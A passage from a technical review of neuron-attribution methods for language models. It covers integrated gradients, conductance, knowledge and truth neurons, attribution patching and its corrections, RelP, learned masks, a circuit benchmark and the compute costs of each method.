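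Even so, the axioms leave room for disagreement. Suppose the output is the smaller of two variables, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and they go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the variables on one at a time and averages over every possible order. It gives each variable half the credit, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. The choice of baseline, path and number of steps can also introduce errors in practice.

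### Following the input through a neuron

A year later, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method from inputs to hidden neurons. Their score, conductance, measures how much of the inputs' credit passes through a given neuron:

$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

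The method interpolates only the input, so every activation in the network changes along with it while the weights stay fixed. Each term of the sum also shows which input acts through the neuron. In a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the input) that carried the effect of the words "not good". On about 4,000 other sentences, the same filters mostly picked out negation and faint praise.

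If all information passes through a layer, the conductances of its neurons add up to the full change in the output. In a transformer, however, the residual stream carries information around each MLP, so the conductances in one MLP account only for the part of the change that passes through that MLP.

Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to using activation as a measure of importance because it can't show the direction of an effect. In many networks activations are never negative, yet a neuron with a positive activation can still push the output down. To compare different scores, they removed filters one at a time and measured how closely each score tracked the resulting drop in the prediction. They did this for an image classifier and for the sentiment model, using 100 inputs for each:

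| Score | Correlation, image model | Correlation, sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Average gradient alone | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation did very badly, but this was the raw activation on one input, not a difference between two sets of prompts. The last row also counts against integration, since a score with no integral came first. Dhamdhere and colleagues replied that removing filters one at a time is close to taking a gradient, which gives that score an unfair advantage. Their reply has some merit, because ablation changes one filter and leaves the input unchanged, whereas conductance follows a change in the whole input, so the two needn't agree.

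Conductance did better on a different test. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to choose a few filters, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish five kinds of image using only those filters. With five filters, average accuracy over four such tasks was 69% for conductance, 57% for activation times gradient and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, it was 88%, 84% and 60%. This shows that the filters contain information about the image, but not that the original network used them.

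Conductance was also slow, because the formula needs the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that most of this work is unnecessary. Move the sum inside the integral. By the chain rule, the terms $(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ then add up to the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path:

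$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}\Big[h_j\big(x^{(k)}\big)-h_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x^{(0)},\dots,x^{(n)}$ are equally spaced points from the baseline to the input. At each step, the researcher measures how far each activation has moved and multiplies that change by the current gradient. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole layer. The activations generally don't move in a straight line, even though the input still does. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later applied this version to a model that ranks search results.

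Shrikumar and colleagues tested their version on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons whose activations had moved furthest from their values on a black image, reset them to those values, and compared the change in the output with the change that the scores predicted. In the second layer, the average error was about 256 for the integrated version and 255 for a single gradient times the change in activation, so integration made no difference in this network. DeepLIFT, which violates implementation invariance, had an error of 146. Shrikumar and colleagues warned against generalising from this result, because a single gradient fails wherever the network saturates. The result does show that a method can satisfy more axioms and still predict ablations less well.

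### Moving the neuron itself

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, left the input alone and interpolated the activation of an MLP neuron instead. Let $P_x(h)$ be the probability of the correct answer to prompt $x$ when the neuron's activation is $h$, and let $\bar h_j$ be its normal activation on that prompt. The score is

$$\text{Attr}(j) = \bar h_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar h_j)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

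The prompt and everything computed before the neuron stay fixed. The activation rises from 0 to its normal value, and the later layers respond.

If the path changes only this neuron's activation, the integral equals $P_x(\bar h_j)-P_x(0)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is exactly the effect of zero ablation, which one extra forward pass would measure directly. Gradients only save time when researchers change many neurons together and get all their gradients from the same backward pass. Dai and colleagues presumably did this, because they needed only 13.3 seconds per fact. With 36,864 MLP neurons, nine prompts per fact and 20 steps per prompt, treating every neuron separately would have required about 6.6 million gradient computations for each fact. If they changed a whole layer together, each neuron's score is its share of the layer's joint effect, which can differ from the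 effect of ablating that neuron alone.

Starting from zero has the same drawback as zero ablation, since many neurons are never near zero in normal use. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, started from the neuron's activation on a counterfactual prompt instead. With "The parents" as $x$ and "The parent" as $x'$, the score is

$$\text{IG}_j(x;x') = \big(h_j(x)-h_j(x')\big)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{h_j\,=\,h_j(x')+\frac{k}{n}\left(h_j(x)-h_j(x')\right)}$$

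The input stays "The parents" throughout, while the activation moves from its value on "The parent" to its value on "The parents". The first factor is the activation difference between the two prompts, so the score is that difference weighted by how much the activation affects the output. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if it is important to the sentence as a whole. For prompts with no counterpart, Marks and colleagues started from an activation of zero, as Dai and colleagues had.

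| Version | What the researcher moves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input, from a neutral baseline to the real one | The weights |
| Knowledge neurons | The activation, from 0 to its normal value | The prompt and all earlier computation |
| Counterfactual interpolation | The activation, from its value on one prompt to its value on another | The second prompt and all earlier computation |

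Marks and colleagues treated the last version as an estimate of activation patching. In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, they compared it with attribution patching, which uses the gradient at a single point. Attribution patching was accurate for most of the units they studied, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrating over ten steps corrected much of this error. A single gradient probably describes the effects of early units least well because they have the most layers after them.

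They worked mainly with features from sparse autoencoders, but their version of the method became standard for neurons too. Arora and colleagues write that most work on tracing circuits uses integrated gradients, although in their tests a method that uses a single backward pass did better.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues produced the method's first well-known result in a language model when they looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. For example, given "The capital of Ireland is ____", BERT should predict "Dublin". Their dataset contained 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace, with an average of nearly nine wordings per relation.

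For each wording, Dai and colleagues computed the scores at the blank and kept every neuron that reached at least a fifth of the highest score. Some of these neurons presumably dealt with grammar or particular words. To remove them, they kept only neurons that met this threshold for most wordings of the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Most were in the top layers. They also ran the same procedure with raw activation as the score and got 3.96 neurons per fact.

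Setting the knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. With the neurons chosen by raw activation, both changes lowered the probability by about 1%. The neurons chosen by integrated gradients were also more specific. Two facts about different relations had 0.09 neurons in common on average, compared with 1.92 when the neurons were chosen by raw activation.

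The fall of 29% is weaker evidence than it looks. The score estimates how much the probability falls when a neuron's activation is set to zero, so setting high-scoring neurons to zero should lower the probability. The effect of doubling the activations is more informative, because the path never goes above the normal activation.

Dai and colleagues also measured the activation of the knowledge neurons on text from the web. It averaged 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first part. For the neurons chosen by raw activation, the averages were 2.472 and 2.312. Those neurons were active on both kinds of sentence, so activation difference would have given them low scores. These results are therefore good evidence against ranking by raw activation, but little evidence about how integrated gradients compares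 with a contrastive method.

They then tried to edit facts by changing the write vectors of each fact's knowledge neurons, subtracting a multiple of the old answer's word vector and adding a multiple of the new one's. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. In another experiment, they erased whole relations by setting the write vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Erasing the place-of-birth relation roughly doubled the model's perplexity on that relation, a measure of how badly it predicts the missing word, but raised it by only 1.1% on other relations.

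A success rate of about a third with four neurons was impressive in 2021, though far from reliable. In two later analyses, researchers argued that the name "knowledge neurons" oversimplifies what these neurons do, since similar edits can also change purely linguistic features. That criticism is about how to interpret the neurons and doesn't cast doubt on the finding that they affect the answers.

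### Neurons for truthful answers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for neurons that help a model give true answers on any subject. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. Each prompt contained a question and two answers, one true and one false, labelled A and B in random order. The target scores were the probabilities of the two labels. For each neuron, Li and colleagues subtracted its attribution for the false answer from its attribution for the true one:

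$$D_j = \text{Attr}_j(\text{true}) - \text{Attr}_j(\text{false})$$

This is the same as attributing the difference between the two probabilities, because attribution is linear. The effects of a neuron that makes both answers more likely cancel out. So do those of a neuron that favours the letter A, because the order of the answers is random.

They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and looked for neurons with high scores on at least 40% of them. They chose candidates on half of the data and tested on the other half whether the average of $D_j$ was above zero, with a correction for the large number of tests. Their "neurons" included units in the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Finally, they set the selected neurons to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA and on two other tests, TriviaQA and MMLU:

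| Model | Neurons set to zero | TruthfulQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
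| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Setting the same number of random neurons to zero changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by less than one point in every model. The most striking result was for Llama 3.1 8B, where zeroing 37 selected neurons out of several hundred thousand lowered accuracy by 19 points. The selected neurons therefore affect the answers.

It is much less clear whether these neurons have to do with truth. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. OLMo 2 7B was already at that level before the intervention, so there was hardly any truthful behaviour to locate. Three other models fell to almost exactly 50%, as they would if they had lost the ability to choose between labelled options. The other two tests don't rule this out, because they were also multiple-choice. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, OLMo 2 7B fell to 28%. A useful control would be a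 two-choice task that has nothing to do with truth, such as picking the longer of two words. If accuracy fell on that task too, it would be more accurate to call these "multiple-choice neurons".

Li and colleagues also set the score threshold by hand for each model. Suppressing the few neurons left by too high a threshold did almost nothing, while too low a threshold made the model stop following instructions. Some of the effect in the table therefore comes from choosing a threshold that produced an effect.

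### Removing the neurons that contribute most

A neuron with a high attribution pushes the model towards an answer, which may be the wrong one. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for influential neurons that make the model worse. They suspected that some neurons implement shortcuts that work on some kinds of question but mislead the model on others. For example, a neuron might link a keyword to a particular option.

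Their target score is the highest logit, whichever token it belongs to, so computing the attributions doesn't require knowing the right answer. They also interpolate something different. The prompt stays fixed, and the neuron's weight $v_j$ in the gate of the MLP rises from zero to its trained value $\hat v_j$:

$$\text{IG}_j = \hat v_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial s(\alpha\hat v_j)}{\partial v_j}\,d\alpha$$

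When the gate weights are zero, the gate is closed and the neuron outputs nothing, so the path again runs from an inactive neuron to a normally active one.

Ali and colleagues averaged the scores over ten questions from a task. They then tried removing the top-scoring neurons from one layer at a time, in steps of 5% of the layer's neurons, and kept the combination of layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy. This search, unlike the attribution, does need the right answers. On the test questions, the pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B improved on all six tasks:

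| Task | Original (%) | Random pruning (%) | Pruning by IG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 59.3 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| MMLU | 63.5 | 63.5 | 66.8 |
| Sentiment, two classes | 88.9 | 88.9 | 92.1 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 48.8 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Yes/no questions | 75.2 | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Cause and effect | 88.8 | 88.8 | 95.2 |

Mistral and Qwen models of similar size also improved on all six. In experiments with Llama 2, ten questions gave better results than twenty.

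It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the attributions and how much from the search. A model with 32 layers offers more than 200 combinations of layer and percentage, so random pruning is a fair control only if its layer and percentage were chosen by the same search. The control's results are also suspiciously stable. Even the smallest pruning percentage removes about 700 neurons from a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, yet random pruning changed accuracy by no more than 0.04 points on any task in the three newer models.

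The selections are also much larger than those in the other experiments. Even the smallest step removes more neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B than contrastive neuron attribution would select in the whole model.

Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to remove a gender shortcut they had deliberately built into a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every member of one profession was male and every member of the other was female. They then used integrated gradients, starting from zero, to rank sparse autoencoder features by their estimated effect on the classifier's output. This narrowed the search to a short list, but a person still had to inspect the top features and judge which ones the classifier ought not to use. After the researchers switched off the features that seemed irrelevant to profession, accuracy at predicting profession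 on balanced data rose from 62% to 88%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

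## The case for replacing both with one backward pass or a learned mask

Activation difference ignores a neuron's effect on the output, and integrated gradients needs many backward passes to measure it. Some researchers would replace both methods. One proposal uses a single gradient per prompt, computed with a backward pass that avoids a few known errors. Another trains the ranking by replacing neurons' activations thousands of times and adjusting the scores based on how the output changes.

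### One gradient per pair of prompts

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed the simplest of these methods. If patching one neuron is a small change, the model should respond almost linearly, and a single gradient predicts the result:

$$\text{AtP}_j = \big(h_j(x)-h_j(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{x}$$

Here $x$ might be "The parents" and $x'$ "The parent". One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimate for every neuron in the model. The formula is the counterfactual version of integrated gradients with only one step.

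Nanda found the approximation decent for small parts of the model, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates and then checking them with real activation patching. A false negative is more serious than a false positive, because a false positive adds only one extra run, while nobody checks a neuron with a low score.

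### Neurons that a single gradient misses

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared these estimates with real activation patching in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes of false negatives.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1. When a weight is close to 1, its gradient is close to 0, even if the patch would bring it down to 0.5. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It corrects the scores of the vectors that determine the attention weights but not those of MLP neurons, so a neuron that acts through a saturated attention weight in a later layer can still be scored too low.

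The second cause, cancellation, does affect neurons. A neuron can influence the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose that the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer:

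$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\text{AtP}_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect makes the direct effect visible. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues used the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" with Beijing as the counterfactual. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

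AtP\*, the method with both corrections, needs about as many extra backward passes as the model has layers, or half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results. In a large model, this is more than the ten passes that researchers often use for integrated gradients. GradDrop also helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair. Plain attribution patching may therefore be good enough for a ranking based on hundreds of pairs.

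Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to estimate what a ranking has missed. The researcher sets aside the top neurons, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given neuron with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed neuron. The same check would work for a ranking by activation difference or integrated gradients. But the check assumes that the effects of neurons roughly add up, which is false when one neuron can take over from another.

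### Freezing the nonlinear operations

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula for attribution patching but changed how the backward pass computes the gradient. In relevance patching, or RelP, the backward pass treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant, fixed at its value on the current prompt:

| Operation | Formula | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
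| Normalisation | $x_i/\text{size}(x)$ | Freeze the size of $x$ |
| Activation function | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | Freeze $\sigma(z)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | Freeze the weights $A_k$ |
| Gated product | $a\,b$ | Halve the gradient |

Treating $\sigma(z)$ as a constant when computing the gradient can help because SiLU, $z\,\sigma(z)$, can have a zero gradient where its output is not zero. At $z=-1.28$, SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28, so its gradient is 0, and multiplying the input by the gradient gives no credit to whatever produced $z$. With $\sigma(z)$ frozen at 0.218, the slope is 0.218, and −1.28 × 0.218 gives the full −0.28.

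The half rule prevents double counting. If the two factors in a gated MLP are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient is 3 for the first factor and 2 for the second, so multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6.

Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method independently, proved that RelP with these rules satisfies the completeness axiom without an integral. Their proof assumes a baseline of zero. When the baseline is another prompt, the frozen values still come from the first prompt, so the scores may not add up to the change in the target score.

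Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 Large, they estimated the effect of patching whole MLP outputs on 100 pairs of such sentences. The correlation with real activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But patching a whole MLP output changes much more than patching one neuron, and Nanda had already warned that single gradients fail for large changes, so attribution patching may need much less correction for single neurons.

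A drawback of the attention rule is that, with the attention weights frozen, a neuron gets no credit for changing which words later attention heads attend to. If that is all the neuron does, its score is zero.

### Agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues were the first to apply RelP to single neurons, and their experiment is the best evidence for it. On the four agreement templates in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP achieved near-perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness with only about 200 units, where each unit is a neuron at one word. Integrated gradients needed more units to do as well, although it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. The researchers tested the circuits in the original model with nothing frozen, so RelP's approximation could affect only which neurons they selected.

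In a repeat of the experiment without pairs, neurons were ranked using only the original sentences, with zero as the baseline. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, under both mean ablation and zero ablation. Working without pairs makes RelP easier to use on behaviours for which nobody can write matching prompts. The researcher still has to know which words to compare, though, because the target score was the difference between the singular and plural verbs.

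In a second experiment, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and used the sum of the five highest logits as the target score. For the Dallas question this gave 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked small groups that seemed to represent Texas, capitals and so on. Changing the activations of most of these groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. A sum of top logits would be less useful for studying refusal, because it scores whichever next tokens are most likely, whether or not they begin a refusal.

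### Training the ranking directly

Every score so far estimates what would happen if someone intervened on a neuron. A learned mask comes from actually intervening, on many neurons at once. Each neuron $j$ gets a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with the mixed activation

$$\alpha_j h_j + (1-\alpha_j)\,h_j(x')$$

where $h_j$ is what the neuron computes in the masked run. A weight of 1 leaves the neuron alone, and a weight of 0 patches it completely. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to preserve the behaviour, usually with a penalty for each neuron kept. The penalty is hard to set, and each setting produces a mask of only one size.

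Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, removed the penalty in a method they published in September 2026. Every neuron has a score $S_j$, which starts at zero. Each training step draws a random budget $k$, the number of neurons to keep, and sets the weights with a soft version of "keep the top $k$":

$$\alpha_j = \sigma(S_j + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j \alpha_j = k$$

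The model runs with these weights, and gradient descent changes the neurons' scores to increase the target score. Suppose three neurons have scores of 2, 0 and −1. With a budget of 1, their weights are 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. With a budget of 2, they are 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. Every weight rises with the budget and the order stays the same, so a single ranking works for every circuit size, and each larger circuit contains the smaller ones.

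There is some evidence that a single ranking loses little. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also trained older kinds of mask separately at several sizes, using whole attention heads and MLPs as units. On average, larger masks contained 97% of the units in smaller masks for one kind of mask, and 90% for another.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the first step all scores are equal, so every neuron has the same weight, $t = k/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. Each activation is then a mixture of its real and counterfactual values, and a random budget picks a random point on the path between the two. Averaging over budgets therefore amounts to integrating along the path. With a step size of $\eta$, the expected first change in the scores is approximately

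$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta S_j] \approx \frac{\eta}{6}\Big(\text{IG}^{*}_j-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{IG}^{*}_i\Big), \qquad \text{IG}^{*}_j=\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_j}\bigg|_{\text{all }\alpha=t}dt$$

The derivative $\partial s/\partial\alpha_j$ is the neuron's gradient times the gap between its two activations, as in attribution patching. The factor $6t(1-t)$ comes from the slope of $\sigma$ and gives most weight to the middle of the path. Subtracting the average does not change the ranking. So the first step gives a form of integrated gradients, and later steps improve on it by measuring each neuron's effect with the low-scoring neurons already patched.

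The proof is for plain gradient descent, but most of their experiments use Adam. With Adam's usual settings, the first step depends only on the sign of each gradient, not its size. This made the method work worse for single neurons than it did with plain gradient descent, until they changed one of those settings.

### A benchmark for circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods like these under the same conditions. The part on circuits covers four models and four tasks: completing the "Mary and John" sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual. Researchers can submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. The units are whole attention heads and MLPs, or the connections between them,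 not single neurons.

A method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model. The benchmark has two scores, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is zero. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is more useful for finding the parts that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for accurate scores. If a method correctly gives a high absolute score to a part that pushes the model towards the wrong answer, that part enters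 the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

For circuits made of connections, Matryoshka attribution took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so 5.6 means the selected circuits preferred the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Training encourages this because it increases the same logit difference that CPR measures, and one way to do so is to leave out parts that favour the wrong answer. The method is useful for finding what promotes a behaviour, but its circuits don't reproduce the full model's balance between parts that favour the right answer and parts that favour the wrong one.

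RelP does less well on the benchmark. For connections in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues report an average CMD of 0.08 for RelP, 0.08 for plain attribution patching and 0.10 for integrated gradients. For whole heads and MLPs, Arora, Acharya and colleagues report an average CPR of 0.46 for attribution patching, 0.72 for RelP and 1.30 for ten-step integrated gradients. AttnLRP, which uses nearly the same rules as RelP, scored 1.32, so one backward pass can match ten here. The main difference is that AttnLRP lets credit flow back through the attention weights, so RelP's frozen attention probably explains its low score.

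### Scores for single neurons

Arora, Acharya and colleagues extended the benchmark to single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, again treating the same neuron at different words as separate units. They used the four agreement templates and four arithmetic tasks, with plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They also added a score called compactness, because CPR says little about small circuits. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, simply because its largest circuits contain most of the model. Compactness is the share of test prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. This gives small circuits much more weight. The averages over the eight tasks are:

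| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Node Pruning (older mask) | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| Differentiable binary masking (older mask) | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka, uniform budgets | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, mostly small budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |

In the CPR column, integrated gradients does no better than a single gradient, and learned masks are far ahead. But integrated gradients clearly beats attribution patching on compactness, which matters more to someone looking for a few hundred neurons. The gap is small for agreement (0.68 against 0.62) and large for arithmetic (0.52 against 0.34). A single gradient may be enough for a simple grammatical choice but miss important neurons in a harder task.

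This comparison doesn't include RelP, so the evidence that it is better than integrated gradients for single neurons comes from agreement, a measure on which a single gradient already does fairly well. AttnLRP, the most similar method in the table, has lower compactness than integrated gradients.

Matryoshka attribution is much better than the older masks, which were each trained for one size. Its advantage over integrated gradients depends on how it draws budgets. With uniform budgets, half of the training steps keep more than half of the neurons, so few steps train small circuits, and compactness is slightly below that of integrated gradients. Drawing mostly small budgets raises compactness to 0.62, just above integrated gradients, but lowers CPR by more than a third. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues switched off the learning, CPR was 1.51 and compactness was 0.60, almost the same as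 for integrated gradients. This fits their proof and means that the gain in CPR comes from the training.

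## What each method costs to run

Activation difference uses the fewest computing resources of any method for ranking neurons, but on a model that fits easily on one graphics processor (GPU), it may finish only a few seconds sooner than integrated gradients. The difference matters more when the model nearly fills the GPU's memory or the software can't compute gradients. Activation difference also doesn't require a target score, which may matter more than computing time for a behaviour like refusal.

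### Counting the passes

Suppose a researcher wants to rank the 458,752 neurons in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using eight prompts that elicit a behaviour and eight that don't. The numbers that follow are calculated rather than measured.

CNA needs 16 forward passes, one for each prompt. RelP also needs 16 backward passes. Integrated gradients with ten steps needs 160 forward and 160 backward passes when the researcher interpolates the input, because one path then moves all the layers together. Interpolating the activations instead requires a separate path for each of the 32 layers, because fixing the activations in every layer at once would stop later neurons from responding to earlier ones. This raises the count to 5,120 forward and 5,120 backward passes. Ablating each of the 458,752 neurons separately on all 16 prompts takes 7,340,032 forward passes.

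To turn these counts into times, assume that the GPU completes 100 passes per second and that a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, which is roughly true when the weights are frozen:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNA | 16 | 0 | 0.2 seconds |
| RelP | 16 | 16 | 0.3 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, layers together | 160 | 160 | 3 seconds |
| Learned mask, 5,000 training steps | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 seconds |
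| Integrated gradients, layers separately | 5,120 | 5,120 | 102 seconds |
| Ablating neurons one at a time | 7,340,032 | 0 | 20 hours |

Integrated gradients takes 20 times as long as CNA here, but the difference is three seconds, which is probably less than the time needed to load the model. The figure for the learned mask uses the number of steps in Arora, Acharya and colleagues' experiments on single neurons. Those steps must run one after another because each depends on the result of the previous one. The ten points on an integrated-gradients path are independent, so they can run in one batch.

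The table leaves out some smaller effects on the amount of computation. CNA needs extra forward passes to find the neurons that are active on almost every prompt, although the researcher can reuse that list for other behaviours. With matched pairs of prompts, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, so eight pairs take 16 forward passes and only 8 backward passes. When integrated gradients treats layers separately, each pass can start at the layer being studied, which saves nearly half the computation.

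Single ablations are so slow because their number depends on the size of the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that activation patching needs passes in proportion to the number of prompts times the number of components, while attribution patching needs them in proportion to the number of prompts alone. CNA, RelP and integrated gradients with all layers together scale the same way as attribution patching. For these methods, a larger model makes each pass slower but doesn't add any passes.

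### Is integrated gradients too expensive for neurons?

In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) argued that integrated gradients is impractical for the millions of neurons in a language model because it needs repeated forward and backward passes. They noted that researchers usually applied such methods to whole hidden states. The objection holds if a search treats every neuron separately, but a single backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons.

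Wang, Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients to find one influential neuron in each layer of an image classifier in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025). Their formula for the amount of computation multiplies the number of layers by the number of neurons per layer and the number of steps. For their smaller models, that is 12 × 3,072 × 20, or 737,280 forward and backward passes per image. Yet they report only 10 to 20 hours per experiment on A40 GPUs. If an experiment covers all 50,000 images in their dataset, that is about a second per image, far too little for so many passes. They mention that the gradients can be computed in parallel, and they presumably shared each pass among many neurons.

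Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, reduces the number of steps without shortening the path. It runs one backward pass per prompt, at a random point between the baseline and the input. The estimate from a single prompt is noisy, but the average over many prompts approaches the same value as the full integral. With a limit of 5,000 backward passes, Arora, Acharya and colleagues could use 5,000 examples for expected gradients but only 500 for ten-step integrated gradients. The ranking would be much noisier with sixteen prompts, so this method suits behaviours with many available examples.

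Measured times also suggest that scoring rarely takes up most of the run time. *Faithfulness to Refusal* scored rows of the weight matrices in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Computing the scores took less than 15 minutes per model on one A100 GPU, including integrated gradients with 16 steps on 128 text samples. Removing different shares of the rows and measuring the damage took another three to nine hours per model. Replacing integrated gradients with a faster score would have saved at most a few minutes.

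### Memory

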